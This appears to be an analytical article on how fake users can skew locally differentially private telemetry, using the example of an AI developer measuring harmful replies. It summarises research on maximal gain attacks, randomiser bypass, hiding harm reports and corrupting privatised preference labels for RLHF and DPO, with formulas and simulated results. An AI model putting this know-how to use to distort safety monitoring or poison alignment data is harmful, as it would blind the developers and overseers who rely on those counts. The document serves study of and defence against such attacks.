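# Fake users in locally private telemetry: can they skew AI safety monitoring?

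## How private telemetry works and where fake reporters enter

Local differential privacy (LDP) lets an organisation collect statistics about a group of people without learning any one person's true answer. Each person's device adds random noise to its answer before sending it, and the organisation corrects for the noise when it works out the total. Companies use LDP for telemetry, the routine reports that software sends back to its maker. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) reports that Google used it to collect default homepages from Chrome, Microsoft to collect application usage from Windows 10, and Apple to collect popular emojis from iOS devices.

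Suppose the maker of an AI assistant wants to know how often its replies do harm. After a conversation, the user's device asks whether the reply was harmful and adds noise to the yes-or-no answer before sending it to the maker, so that a yes about a conversation on self-harm reveals little about the user. If the estimated share of harmful replies jumps, the maker looks for the cause. Now suppose somebody registers a few thousand accounts and sends answers of their own choosing, to hide a real jump or create a false one. The maker receives noisy answers from everybody and cannot tell which are fake. How much the fake answers distort the estimate depends on the noise and on how the maker corrects for it.

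The scenario is hypothetical, but Apple runs something similar for another purpose, which is to learn which prompts are popular so that it can test its models on them. Apple says it randomly polls devices whose users have opted in, asking whether each device has seen a particular fragment of a prompt for Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. A device replies with either the true signal or a randomly selected one. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it.

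### The guarantee

Let A be the procedure that turns a true answer into a report. In the form that Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, give, A satisfies ε-LDP if, for every pair of true answers v and v′ and every possible report y,

Pr[A(v) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(v′) = y].

The privacy budget, ε, caps how much more likely a report can be under one true answer than under another. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. At ε = 0, reports reveal nothing about the true answers, so they are perfectly private but useless. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, a report can be at most three times as likely under one answer as under another. At ε = 4, the value Apple gives for emoji counts in a description of its LDP system, that limit is about 55 times. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee protects a user even if the company is malicious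 and colludes with every other participant.

### One yes-or-no question

The simplest local method is randomised response, which dates from surveys on sensitive topics in the 1960s. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), the paper behind Google's Chrome system, explains it with two coins. The respondent flips the first in secret and tells the truth if it comes up tails. If it comes up heads, the second coin decides the answer. The respondent gives the true answer three times in four, and anyone who said yes can claim that the coins decided it.

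In the general version, the device sends the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite with probability q = 1 − p, so a device whose true answer is no sends a false yes with probability q. The ratio p/q equals e^ε, the maximum allowed under the definition. The two-coin version has ε = ln 3, so p = 0.75 and q = 0.25.

The raw share of yes reports is misleading, because many of them are false. If a fraction f of users have a true yes, the expected share of yes reports is fp + (1 − f)q, or q + f(p − q). The server knows p and q, observes the share, and solves for f:

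estimated f = (share of yes reports − q) / (p − q).

If 2,000 of 100,000 honest devices received a harmful reply and ε = ln 3, then on average 1,500 of those 2,000 report yes, and so do 24,500 of the other 98,000. The server receives 26% yes reports, subtracts 25%, and divides by 0.5 to get 2%, which is correct. Chance alone gives the estimated count a standard deviation of about 270 devices. Fewer than 6% of the yes reports come from devices that received a harmful reply, so the server learns very little about a device from a single yes.

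The correction formula adds 1.5 to the estimated number of users for each reported yes and subtracts 0.5 for each reported no. On average, an honest device with a true yes contributes 1 (0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5), and an honest device with a true no contributes 0. These averages are correct only if devices randomise their answers as the protocol requires. Erlingsson and colleagues state that their version of the formula assumes "absolute compliance with the randomization protocol". With a smaller ε, the gap p − q narrows and each report changes the estimate more.

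In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain why a better way of calculating the estimate does not remove the problem. Privacy requires each message to depend only weakly on the user's data, so a large change in what users experience changes the messages only slightly. To detect the large change, the server must respond strongly to small changes in the messages, including those caused by fake users.

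### Many categories

A developer would probably want to know which of d categories of harm a reply fell into, with "none" as one of them, rather than just a yes or a no. Estimating the fraction of users in each category is called frequency estimation. Wang and colleagues fit the three standard methods into one scheme, in which a report "supports" a category if the server counts it towards that category. Let p now be the probability that an honest report supports the user's true category, and q the probability that it supports any given other category. As before, the server estimates the fraction of users in a category by taking the share of reports that support it, subtracting q, and dividing by p − q. The same algebra shows that this estimate is correct on average.

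| Method | What the device sends | What the report supports | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomised response (kRR) | One category | That category alone | e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1) | 1/(e^ε + d − 1) |
| Optimised unary encoding (OUE) | A string of d bits | Every category whose bit is 1 | 1/2 | 1/(e^ε + 1) |
| Optimised local hashing (OLH) | A hash function and a bucket number | Every category that the function puts in that bucket | 1/2 | 1/(e^ε + 1) |

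K-ary randomised response extends the coin method to a list of k categories. The device reports its true category with probability p and otherwise reports a different one at random. Its weakness is that p falls as the list grows. With 32 categories and ε = 1, an honest device reports its true category only about 8% of the time.

Under optimised unary encoding, the device starts with a string of d zeros, puts a 1 in the place of its true category, and then randomises every bit separately. The 1 stays a 1 with probability one half, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Because there is only one true 1 and there are many 0s, Wang and colleagues use the whole privacy budget to keep the 0s accurate. With 32 categories and ε = 1, an honest device's string contains about nine 1s, so its report supports about nine categories at once.

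Optimised local hashing reaches the same accuracy with a much shorter message. A hash function is a fixed rule that assigns each category to one of a smaller number of buckets. The device picks a hash function at random and finds the bucket of its true category. It keeps that bucket about half the time and otherwise switches to another, then sends the function and the resulting bucket. The best number of buckets is e^ε + 1, rounded to a whole number (the values of p and q in the table ignore the rounding). At ε = 1 Cao and colleagues use four buckets, so a report on 32 categories supports about eight of them.

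Wang and colleagues recommend k-ary randomised response when the number of categories, d, is below 3e^ε + 2, which at ε = 1 means ten categories or fewer. For more categories they prefer unary encoding, or local hashing if sending d bits is too much. The choice affects accuracy a good deal even when everyone is honest. With 100,000 users, 32 categories and ε = 1, their variance formulas give a typical error of about 1,050 users per category for k-ary randomised response and about 610 for the other two.

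### What the server can check

Under LDP, if one true answer can produce a given report, every other true answer can produce it too, with a probability that is not very different. No such report therefore proves that its sender lied. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021) conclude in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* that the randomness that gives honest users plausible deniability also gives it to attackers. The server can safely reject only reports outside the set of allowed outputs, such as a category that does not exist or a bit string of the wrong length.

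An allowed report can still look odd. Cao and colleagues give the example of a unary-encoding string with a single 1, which genuine users rarely send. With 32 categories and ε = 1, a device whose true category matches that 1 sends the string about three times in 100,000. Thousands of these strings arriving together would be suspicious, but any one of them could come from a genuine user, and an attacker can add a few more 1s to each string to make it look ordinary.

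Kato and colleagues distinguish two ways a fake user can lie. In input manipulation, the user chooses a false answer but follows the randomising procedure. In output manipulation, the user skips the procedure and sends whichever allowed report helps most. In the yes-or-no example with ε = ln 3, a fake user who falsely claims harm but randomises honestly adds 1 to the estimated count on average, the same as a genuine victim, while one who always sends yes adds 1.5. The difference matters more for someone who wants to hide harm. A fake user who answers no and randomises honestly adds nothing to the count on average and only dilutes the percentage, but one who always sends no subtracts 0.5 with each report, which cancels genuine complaints.

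Input manipulation works against any count of unverified users, with or without privacy, so Cheu and colleagues treat it as the baseline. If fake users make up 5% of reporters, false answers alone can shift the result by about five percentage points. Only the additional shift from output manipulation is specific to LDP. Kato and colleagues regard output manipulation as the realistic case, since the randomising code runs on a machine that the attacker controls completely, and the attacker has little apparent reason to leave that code alone.

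Two variants complicate the division. *PEEL* (2025) lists "rule poisoning" as a separate class, in which the attacker tampers with the randomiser's settings but leaves the rest of the procedure running. On Kato and colleagues' broad definition, this is another form of output manipulation. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) analyses the other variant, selective dropout, in which a fake user produces one valid report and withholds it if it does not help. Kato and colleagues had excluded users who refuse to take part or stop early, reasoning that they cannot influence the estimate. That is right for users whose decision to leave does not depend on what their report contains. In the example above, a fake user who claims harm and withholds every no adds 1.125 on average, which is more than an ordinary false answer adds but less than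 a yes sent without randomisation.

Other privacy models narrow the attacker's options but require trust in someone or something besides the user's own device. In central differential privacy, as NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* describes it, a trusted curator gathers the true answers and adds noise once, to the result, which needs far less noise overall. Users add no noise themselves, so a fake user can only lie about the answer. A trusted execution environment can take the curator's place. NIST describes this as a protected area of a processor where programs compute on data without revealing it to the processor's owner. In shuffling, which lies between the local and central models, devices add a little noise and a partly trusted intermediary mixes the reports before passing them on. Fake users can still skip their share of the noise, as *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate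 and Robust Frequency Estimation* (2025) notes in proposing to move the randomness to the intermediary. False answers remain possible in all of these designs. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) concedes that no protocol can fundamentally prevent them, though each false answer can change a count by no more than a constant.

### What the attacker can do

The attack papers assume an attacker with broadly similar powers. The attacker controls some accounts or devices, can coordinate them, and can send any allowed report from each. The attacker also knows the number of categories, ε and the support rule, because the encoding and randomising steps run on users' own devices, where anyone can study them. The attacker cannot break into the server or alter what honest devices send, and the server does not know which reporters are fake.

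Cao and colleagues cite underground-market prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, so 5,000 accounts would cost $150 to $2,500. Those prices are old and apply to web accounts. A system that counts physical devices might be more expensive to fool. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) still assumes cheap accounts or devices hijacked by malware. It adds that an attacker can vary the fake users from one period to the next, so suspending some of them does not end the attack.

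Privacy protections can make it harder to defend against fake reports. Apple's LDP system limits how many reports a device sends per day for each use case, and the device itself applies this limit. The reports carry no device identifier, and the server discards IP addresses and any links between records on arrival. An analyst who later suspected an attack could therefore not check whether thousands of reports came from one address.

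The designers of the early systems worried mostly about attackers who want to learn users' secrets. Erlingsson and colleagues consider three types of these attackers, who differ in how many reports they can see, and none who tries to distort the totals. Yet one of the first uses of their system was close to safety monitoring. Google collected homepage settings from about 14 million Chrome users a day to find out which unwanted programs were changing them, and found 31 unexpected homepage domains. The people behind such programs had a motive to distort that count, and they already had software running on some of the machines that reported.

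Papers differ in how they count fake users, which affects any comparison of their results. Cao et al. and Kato et al. add m fake users to n genuine ones, which fits an attacker who buys accounts. Cheu et al. and Sun et al. have the attacker take over m of n existing users, which fits malware and also removes m honest answers from the data. Below, n counts only genuine users, m counts fake ones, and β = m/(n + m) is the fake share of all reporters. Results for "m of n" corrupted users are restated in terms of β. The choice of method makes little difference when fake users are few. For example, 5,000 fakes are 4.8% of the total if they join 100,000 genuine users and 5% if they replace 5,000 of them.

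## What can be proved about every local protocol

Cheu and colleagues proved a limit on how much any non-interactive local protocol can reduce the influence of fake users. In these protocols, each device sends a single message and the server sends no follow-up questions that depend on earlier messages. Devices may use different randomising procedures and share a public string of random numbers, and the server may analyse the messages by any method, including those designed for data with outliers. The class includes randomised response, which the yes-or-no example above used, as well as unary encoding and local hashing. Cheu and colleagues leave open whether protocols with several rounds could resist fake users better.

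### Two populations that send the same messages

Suppose that ε = ln 3, half of the genuine users have a true yes, and each reporter is fake with probability 5%. Fake users always send yes, so on average 52.5% of the reports the server receives are yes. Suppose instead that there are no fake users and 55% of people have a true yes. On average, three quarters of that 55% and a quarter of the other 45% report yes, which is also 52.5% of all reports.

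Each report has the same probabilities in both cases, so no calculation on the reports can tell the two cases apart. The usual formula returns 55%, which is right in the second case and five points too high in the first. A server that answered 52.5% would be wrong by 2.5 points in both. If the devices added no noise, the same fake users could raise the estimate from 50% to only 52.5%.

Cheu and colleagues extend the argument to every protocol using a known fact about private procedures for yes-or-no answers. Any such procedure, however elaborate its messages, behaves as if the device first ran randomised response and then drew its message from one of two fixed distributions, one for a randomised yes and one for a randomised no. An attacker who knows the procedure can work out the "yes" distribution and have every fake user draw from it. The rest of the example then applies.

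The size of the effect depends on the gap p − q from randomised response. In the example, fake users raise the share of randomised yeses by β/2. The server divides by p − q to estimate the true share, so its estimate rises by cβ/2, where c = 1/(p − q) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, c is 2.16. At ε = 0.1 it is about 20, and 5% of reporters could make an evenly divided population look unanimous. At ε = 4 it is only 1.04, so on a single yes-or-no question a fake user gains almost nothing by skipping the randomiser. For small ε, c is close to 2/ε, so the error is of order β/ε, which means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

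The formal theorem has weaker constants. The attacker has a fixed budget of fake users, so the proof selects each reporter with probability β/2 instead of β to make exceeding that budget unlikely, and it requires more than 18 fake users. If a protocol's estimate of the share is off by less than cβ/8 at least 95% of the time in the honest case, then it is off by at least cβ/8 at least 75% of the time in the attacked case. Fake users can shift randomised response's estimate by at most cβ. With ε = 1 and 5% fake users, the theorem guarantees the attacker an error of 1.4 percentage points, and the most the attacker can add under randomised response is 10.8. Cheu and colleagues conjecture that randomised response is the most robust protocol possible for this question.

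### More categories, more skew

Cheu and colleagues measure the error in the whole distribution by adding up the absolute errors in all d categories. On this measure, fake users who only lie about their answers can skew the distribution by about β, while those who choose their messages freely can skew it by about β√d/ε.

The proof reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question. The attacker splits the categories at random into two halves and tries to make the first half look more common than it is. One message reveals little about which half the user's category is in. Privacy limits how far the probability of a message can vary from one category to another, and averaging over a random half of the categories cancels most of the remaining variation, much as the average of many coin flips settles near one half. This leaves a difference of about ε/√d between the halves. For telling the halves apart,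 the messages therefore behave as if the devices had a privacy budget of about ε/√d, and the yes-or-no result with that smaller budget gives β√d/ε.

This theorem assumes that ε is below 1, so it does not cover settings such as ε = 4. The general form of the bound is also smaller by a factor of √(log N), where N = n + m is the total number of reporters. This factor disappears if the protocol uses a fixed number of different randomisers and fixed-length messages.

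Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, removed the logarithm, but for a stronger attacker, who reads the messages that all devices intend to send before choosing which ones to replace. They calculated how many messages an attacker would have to change, on average, to make one population's messages look like another's. An attacker who can change twice that many will succeed at least half the time. This theorem is hard to compare with the one by Cheu and colleagues because the attackers differ. Someone who only buys accounts cannot read other people's reports, so the theorem by Cheu and colleagues is the relevant one for that threat.

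The same method shows that short messages also make the data easier to skew. Acharya and colleagues find that if devices add no noise but send only ℓ bits each, fake users can still skew the distribution by about β√(d/2^ℓ). With 32 categories and one-bit messages, this is about 4β, compared with β when every device names its category in full. A company that removed the noise but kept the one-bit messages would therefore remove only part of the weakness.

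The table gives the rates that Cheu and colleagues derive for several tasks, without constants and, in the last two columns, without logarithms.

| What the server estimates | Error with honest users | Error that fake users can add | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 1/(ε√N) | β/ε | ε |
| Frequencies of d categories, counting only the largest error | √(log d)/(ε√N) | β/ε | ε |
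| Frequencies of d categories, adding up all errors | d/(ε√N) | β√d/ε | ε/√d |
| Average of d-dimensional vectors, such as updates for training a model | √d/(ε√N) | β/ε | ε |

Collecting more reports reduces the error from honest users but not the error from fake users, which depends only on their share of the reporters.

### The breakdown point

The last column of the table gives the breakdown point, the share of fake users above which a protocol can no longer guarantee a useful estimate. For the whole distribution, the breakdown point follows from the skew. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on the summed measure, so once β√d/ε reaches a constant of about that size, the estimate may have little to do with what genuine users reported. This happens when β is about ε/√d.

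An attack can matter at a second, much lower threshold, which Cheu and colleagues call the significance point, where fake users add as much error as the privacy noise does. For estimates of the whole distribution, this threshold is about √(d/N) as a share of users. The privacy budget cancels out because a smaller ε magnifies the noise and the attack equally. With d = 32 categories and N = 200,000 reporters, the threshold is 1.3%, or about 2,500 fake users. With 20 million reporters, it is about 25,000 fake users, so a hundredfold increase in reporters raises the number of fake users needed only tenfold.

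Both thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the constants they omit are important. At ε = 1 and d = 32, the formula ε/√d gives a breakdown point of 18%, but in simulations that Cheu and colleagues added to the journal version of their paper, a protocol with nearly the best possible robustness broke down at about 5%.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

That protocol is called HST, and it uses public randomness. For each device, the server publishes a random list of d signs, one plus or minus per category. A device whose true category is the seventh looks up the seventh sign on its list and sends it through randomised response. The server multiplies the whole list by the sign it receives and by c, then averages the results over all devices. Each device's multiplied list has, on average, a 1 for its true category and a 0 for every other category, because the other signs are unrelated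 to the one the device looked up.

A fake user in this protocol can send only plus or minus, and either message pushes some categories up and others down in a pattern that the attacker did not choose. Different fake users have different lists, so their effects partly cancel. Cheu and colleagues show that the total skew stays within about β√d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the attacker sees all the lists before deciding which devices to take over. This matches their lower bound for arbitrary protocols.

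If each device instead draws its own list of signs and sends the whole list, multiplied by the randomised sign, the server's estimates have exactly the same distribution as before when all users are honest. But fake users can now all send the same list, so their contributions don't cancel, and the skew rises to about βd/ε. The simplest extension of randomised response, with one randomised bit per category, has the same weakness. Optimised unary encoding and optimised local hashing leave the attacker similar freedom.

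Cheu and colleagues compared the two versions of HST in simulations with 200,000 reporters, ε = 1 and genuine answers spread evenly over the categories. They counted a protocol as broken when the summed error reached 0.5, and took the median of 896 trials for each setting.

| Categories | ε/√d | Breakdown of HST | Breakdown when devices choose the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | about 18% | about 7% |
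| 8 | 35% | about 12% | about 3% |
| 16 | 25% | about 8% | under 2% |
| 32 | 18% | about 5% | far below 1% |

The bare formula gets the trend roughly right but overstates HST's robustness about threefold throughout. Even the simulated figures are upper bounds, since a better attack might break the protocol with fewer fake users. Cheu and colleagues also note that an error well below 0.5 would be unacceptable in most applications. The last column agrees with a simple calculation. If every fake user pushes every category by c/N, a summed error of 0.5 requires a fake share of 0.5/(cd), which is 5.8% for four categories and 0.7% for 32.

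In another simulation, with 50,000 reporters and device-chosen signs, Cheu and colleagues measured the total error over half of the 32 categories. The error was below 0.05 without fake users and roughly tripled when 250 fake users, 0.5% of the total, took part.

### Better analysis on the server

Public randomness is one way to get close to the limit. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022) gives another, in which the devices randomise independently and the server does the extra work. It combines a randomiser from the same family as Google's RAPPOR with an estimation algorithm that runs in reasonable time and looks for groups of reports that distort the result. The error from fake users is then of order β√d/ε, up to a logarithm in β. The extra factor of √d in the weaker version of HST thus comes from simple averaging, and a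 server can in principle remove it afterwards, though it cannot reduce the error below order β√d/ε.

Their setting is more general than the one above. The data arrive in batches of k reports, for instance from hospitals with k patients each, and the attacker fully controls a share β of the batches. Each patient's answer goes through the randomiser separately. Earlier work had shown that, without privacy, fake batches add an error of about β/√k, because a server can notice when the mix of answers inside a batch is too unusual. Chhor and Sentenac prove that with local privacy the error is (β/ε)√(d/k). They interpret this as a loss of sample size, with k private reports worth only kε²/d ordinary ones. At ε = 1 with 32 categories, a batch of 3,200 private reports is worth about as much as 100 ordinary ones.

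Batches still help considerably. If the server could attribute reports to organisations with 100 members each, a given share of fake organisations would cause one tenth of the error caused by the same share of fake individuals. But fake accounts that an attacker registers separately do not arrive grouped into batches, and a system that discards the links between reports cannot group them.

Chhor and Sentenac also show that the best randomiser does not depend on how many users are fake. A company that learned of an attack would therefore not need to reconfigure its users' devices. It would only need to change the server's calculation, because the estimator that is best when every user is honest is not good enough when some are fake.

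That last finding depends on when the attacker intervenes. *On robustness and local differential privacy* (Li, Berrett and Yu, 2022) studies input manipulation, where the bad data enter before the randomiser runs. For each of the four problems it covers, including mean and median estimation, it identifies a private procedure that is already robust without further changes. In these problems, the overall error is determined by the larger of the error due to privacy and the error due to bad data, so a smaller ε does not make the bad data more harmful.

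### Preference labels

The same question of order arises in training language models. Developers collect preference labels by showing a person two replies to a prompt and asking which is better. They use the labels either to train a reward model that scores replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to adjust the language model directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each label is a yes-or-no answer, so randomised response can protect it.

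*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares two orders in which labels can be corrupted and randomised. In "corruption-then-LDP", an attacker changes up to a share β of the true labels, and every label then goes through randomised response. In "LDP-then-corruption", the attacker replaces up to a share β of the labels after randomised response. In both cases the attacker may inspect the data before choosing which labels to change. Only the labels are private, so the prompts and replies reach the developer unaltered.

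Their algorithm corrects each label as the formula for yes-or-no counts does, by subtracting q and multiplying by c. Flipping a true label before randomisation changes the corrected label by 1 on average, while flipping the label after randomisation changes it by c, because the correction multiplies the change. The bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one differ accordingly.

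| Analysis | Labels corrupted before randomisation | Labels corrupted after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward model, varied training data | β | cβ |
| Linear reward model, without that assumption | √β | c√β |
| *SquareχPO*, general models | √β | √(cβ) |

The entries leave out constants, including one that grows quickly with the strength of people's preferences. "Varied" means the pairs of replies differ in every direction the reward model can represent. Without this assumption the bound is much weaker, because a corrupted share of 1% of labels enters it as 10%. A separate term for sampling error is the same for both orders. It grows with c and shrinks as the developer collects more labels, whereas the terms in the table do not shrink. If some fake users lie and others skip the randomiser, their contributions add.

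The last row comes from *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which drops the assumption of a linear model. The attacker can no longer choose which labels to corrupt. Each label comes from a bad source with probability β, independently of the others. *SquareχPO* replaces the usual logarithmic loss, which can grow without limit when a label contradicts the model, with a bounded squared error. This limits the influence of any single false label. Privacy now multiplies the corruption term by √c instead of c, which at ε = 0.1 means 4.5 instead of 20. The paper also treats central differential privacy, where an attacker can act only before the developer adds noise, and the errors from privacy and corruption add instead of multiplying. Its central method is a theoretical benchmark, because it is too slow to run on large models.

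These results are weaker than the theorems of Cheu and colleagues in one respect. They are upper bounds, which guarantee how well particular algorithms perform but do not prove that corruption after randomisation must be worse for every algorithm. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor c is unavoidable when the training data are varied, and suspect that √c may be enough otherwise. We have good reason to believe the first conjecture at least in a simple case. If all the labels concerned the same two replies, the developer would be estimating the share of people who prefer the first, and the lower bound for yes-or-no questions would apply.

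Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 large, an early language model. They used 1,697 synthetic examples about finance, each with a cautious and a risky reply, and corrupted each label with probability 10%. A second language model judged how often the trained model's replies beat those of the model before preference training. At ε = 1 the win rate was 69.6% with corruption before randomisation and 65.4% with corruption after it. At ε = 0.5 the rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. The lower win rates with corruption after randomisation fit the theory, but at ε = 1 the gap is smaller than the standard deviation across the five runs, about five points.

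The experiment also tests less than the theorems cover. The corrupted labels were picked at random rather than to do the most damage, and the order of events mattered only because it changed how many labels ended up wrong. Going by the procedure Zhou and colleagues describe, the two orders left about 32% and 34% of labels wrong at ε = 1, and 40% and 44% at ε = 0.5.

### One chosen category

A safety team would usually care more about one category, such as replies that encourage self-harm, than about the whole distribution. The factor of √d comes from adding up small errors in many categories, so it does not apply to a single one. With 32 categories, a summed error of 0.5 is an average of 1.6 percentage points per category. The attack in the proof also splits the categories at random, so the attacker does not choose which ones rise.

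An attacker who knows the protocol can do better by aiming at one category. In HST, each fake user looks up the target's sign on the public list and sends exactly that sign. Every fake report then adds c to the target's total, whatever the signs of the other categories. Suppose ε = 1, the target's true frequency is 1 in 32, and 5% of reporters are fake. The server's estimate for the target rises from 3.1% to about 13.8%, compared with 8.0% if the fake users lied about their category but followed the protocol.

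The version in which devices choose their own signs gives the same 13.8%, so public randomness brings no benefit for a single category. It does help when the attacker wants to move many categories together. To raise the combined share of 16 categories, a fake user can contribute 16c if devices choose the signs, but only about 3.1c on average under HST. Under the other standard protocols, how much an attacker can gain in a chosen category depends on which categories each report can support, and the maximal gain attack exploits this.

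The theorems also assume that the server sees only the messages from one round of reports. In practice, two populations that send identical messages may still differ in when their accounts were created or how often they report, and a developer may know from last month's count that a figure of 55% is implausible. The proofs also don't estimate how much fake users cost an attacker. A 5% share means 10,000 devices in a system with 200,000 reporters and a million in a system with 20 million, and the attacker's cost depends on what the company requires before it lets a device report.

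## Simulated attacks that promote chosen categories

The proofs so far mostly concern the whole distribution. Cao and colleagues calculated how far fake users can raise the estimates of categories the attacker picks in advance. Their formulas cover k-ary randomised response, optimised unary encoding and optimised local hashing, and follow from the correction the server applies to the reports.

### How much one fake report counts

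Suppose that a fraction f of genuine users belong to the target category, and that each fake report supports it with probability s. The expected share of supporting reports is then

(1 − β) × [q + f(p − q)] + βs,

and the server subtracts q and divides by p − q to get an estimate of (1 − β)f + β(s − q)/(p − q). Without fake users the estimate would average f, so the expected gain is

β × [(s − q)/(p − q) − f].

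Each fake report counts as (s − q)/(p − q) genuine members. If a fake user claims the target category and randomises honestly, s equals p and the report counts as one member. If the fake user always sends a supporting report, s is 1 and the report counts as (1 − q)/(p − q) members, which is 1.5 in the yes-or-no example with ε = ln 3. The formula subtracts f at the end because fake users make the genuine members a smaller share of all reporters.

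An attacker may have r targets, with a combined true frequency of f_T. If a fake report supports S of them on average, the gains add up to

β × [(S − rq)/(p − q) − f_T].

Once the fake users are in place, S is the only quantity here that their reports can change. An attack therefore maximizes its expected gain by having every fake user send a report that supports as many targets as possible. Cao and colleagues call this the maximal gain attack.

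### Three attacks compared

Cao and colleagues compare the maximal gain attack with two simpler ones. In the crudest, each fake user sends a report chosen at random from all those the protocol allows. In the other, an input manipulation attack, each fake user picks a target at random, claims it as a true answer and randomises it as the protocol requires.

How the attacker builds a maximal gain report depends on the protocol. Under k-ary randomised response, a report can support only one category, so each fake user reports one of the targets. Under unary encoding, a report is a string with one bit per category, and the fake user sets every target's bit to 1. To disguise the report, the attacker also sets random other bits to 1 until the string has about as many 1s as an honest report. With one target, 32 categories and ε = 1, the attacker adds seven extra 1s.

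Under local hashing, the attacker looks for a hash function that puts all the targets in one bucket and reports that bucket. For a single target, any function works. With the four buckets used at ε = 1, a random function puts five targets together about once in 256 tries. Cao and colleagues found that a few hundred tries per fake user nearly reached the theoretical gain. Ten targets land together only about once in 260,000 tries. The experiments stopped at 1,000 tries, so with ten targets each fake user supported only some of them.

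| Attack | k-ary randomised response | Unary encoding | Local hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reports | β(r/d − f_T) | β(r − f_T) | −βf_T |
| False answer, honestly randomised | β(1 − f_T) | β(1 − f_T) | β(1 − f_T) |
| Maximal gain | β(1 − f_T) + β(d − r)/(e^ε − 1) | β(2r − f_T) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1) | β(2r − f_T) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1) |

The middle row is the same for all three protocols and does not contain ε, because the server's correction is accurate for anyone who follows the procedure.

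In the bottom row, the terms divided by e^ε − 1 are the gain from privacy noise, and they grow without limit as ε approaches zero. For k-ary randomised response, this term also grows with d − r, the number of categories that are not targets, because p falls as the list of categories grows and the server has to give each report more weight. For the other two protocols, the gain does not depend on the length of the list, but it grows with the number of targets because one report can support them all. The 2r comes from setting p = 1/2. An honest device supports its own category only half the time, so the server counts each supporting report at least double, and a fake user who always supports the target gets that extra weight every time.

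With ε = 1, a fake share of 5% and one target category with a true frequency of 1%, the maximal gain under unary encoding is 0.05 × (2 − 0.01) + 0.1/1.718, or about 15.8 percentage points, so the server would estimate the category at 16.8%. False answers that go through the randomiser add 4.95 points. Random strings also add 4.95 points, because a random bit is 1 half the time, as is the target bit of a user who really belongs to the category. However, they raise every other category too. Under local hashing, the maximal gain is the same, but random reports slightly lower the target's estimate.

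Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker with a single target can get the full gain by encoding the false answer and switching off the randomiser, without solving any optimisation problem. Under unary encoding this produces the suspicious string with a single 1, but under local hashing the report looks like any other.

Cao and colleagues study only promotion, but the same formula applies to an attacker who wants to hide a category. Setting s to 0 gives the largest possible reduction in the estimate, which is 5.9 points under unary encoding in this example. The server would estimate a category with a true frequency of 1% at about −5%.

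K-ary randomised response does much worse in the same example if the list is long, with a maximal gain of 95 points for 32 categories. Cao and colleagues prove that it is less secure than the other two protocols once d exceeds (2r − 1)(e^ε − 1) + 3r, which for one target at ε = 1 means five categories or more. Wang and colleagues, going by accuracy alone, recommend it for up to ten. A developer with ten categories who followed that advice would roughly double the attacker's gain, from 15.8 points to 31. With ten targets the threshold rises to 63 categories, because under k-ary randomised response each fake user can promote only one target.

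### Replayed data and the most common items

Cao and colleagues used three populations. The first is synthetic, with 1,000,000 users and 1,024 items that follow Zipf's distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The second comes from San Francisco Fire Department records of 548,868 alarm calls. Each call stands for a user, and the user's item is the ID of the responding unit, one of 244. The third comes from 2017 US census data (IPUMS), with 389,894 people and 102 cities.

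The choice of population matters little for frequency estimation because it affects the formulas only through d and f_T. Most results in this part of the paper come from evaluating the formulas at different settings, with experiments to check the two local-hashing attacks that depend on how real hash functions behave. With ten targets on the census data, 5% fake users and no countermeasure, the combined gain was 272 points under k-ary randomised response, 158 under unary encoding and 118 under local hashing. These totals would reveal a problem because frequencies cannot add up to more than 100%. A gain of 15.8 points on one category need not exceed that limit, but on the synthetic data it is 82 times the standard deviation of the honest estimate.

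The results for heavy hitters, the most common items, depend more on the data. When there are too many possible items to count each one, as with prompts or web addresses, a server can look only for the most common. Cao and colleagues attacked the Prefix Extending Method, which writes every item as a string of bits and divides the users into groups, ten in these tests. The first group reports only the first few bits of its items, through local hashing, and the server keeps the 20 most common prefixes. The next group reports slightly longer prefixes, and the server considers only those that extend one of the 20 it kept. After the last group, 20 complete items remain. Every group includes some fake users, who support the prefixes of the target items.

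With 5% fake users, the maximal gain attack put ten randomly chosen items in the top 15 on all three datasets. It could also put 15 chosen items in the top 20, leaving room for only five genuine ones. The two simpler attacks got no targets onto the list, even with 10% fake users. A false answer supports only one target, so ten targets split the fake users ten ways, whereas a report with a well-chosen hash function can support several targets at once. An attacker who bypasses the randomiser could therefore displace most of the real entries in a list that a developer uses to discover new kinds of misuse.

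The main uncertainty is whether an attacker could reach 5%. Cao and colleagues assume the fake share rather than measure it, as do all the other attack papers discussed here. In these populations, 5% means about 52,600, 28,900 and 20,500 fake users. None of the researchers attacked a live service, where the operator might limit registrations, require a genuine device or compare the result with last month's. The replayed populations also differ from users of an AI system. Fire engines and cities have stable frequencies, with wide gaps between the common and the rare, and nobody knows whether complaints about an AI model look similar. This matters more for the heavy-hitter and ranking results, which depend on those gaps, than for the frequency formulas.

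### Does stronger privacy weaken security?

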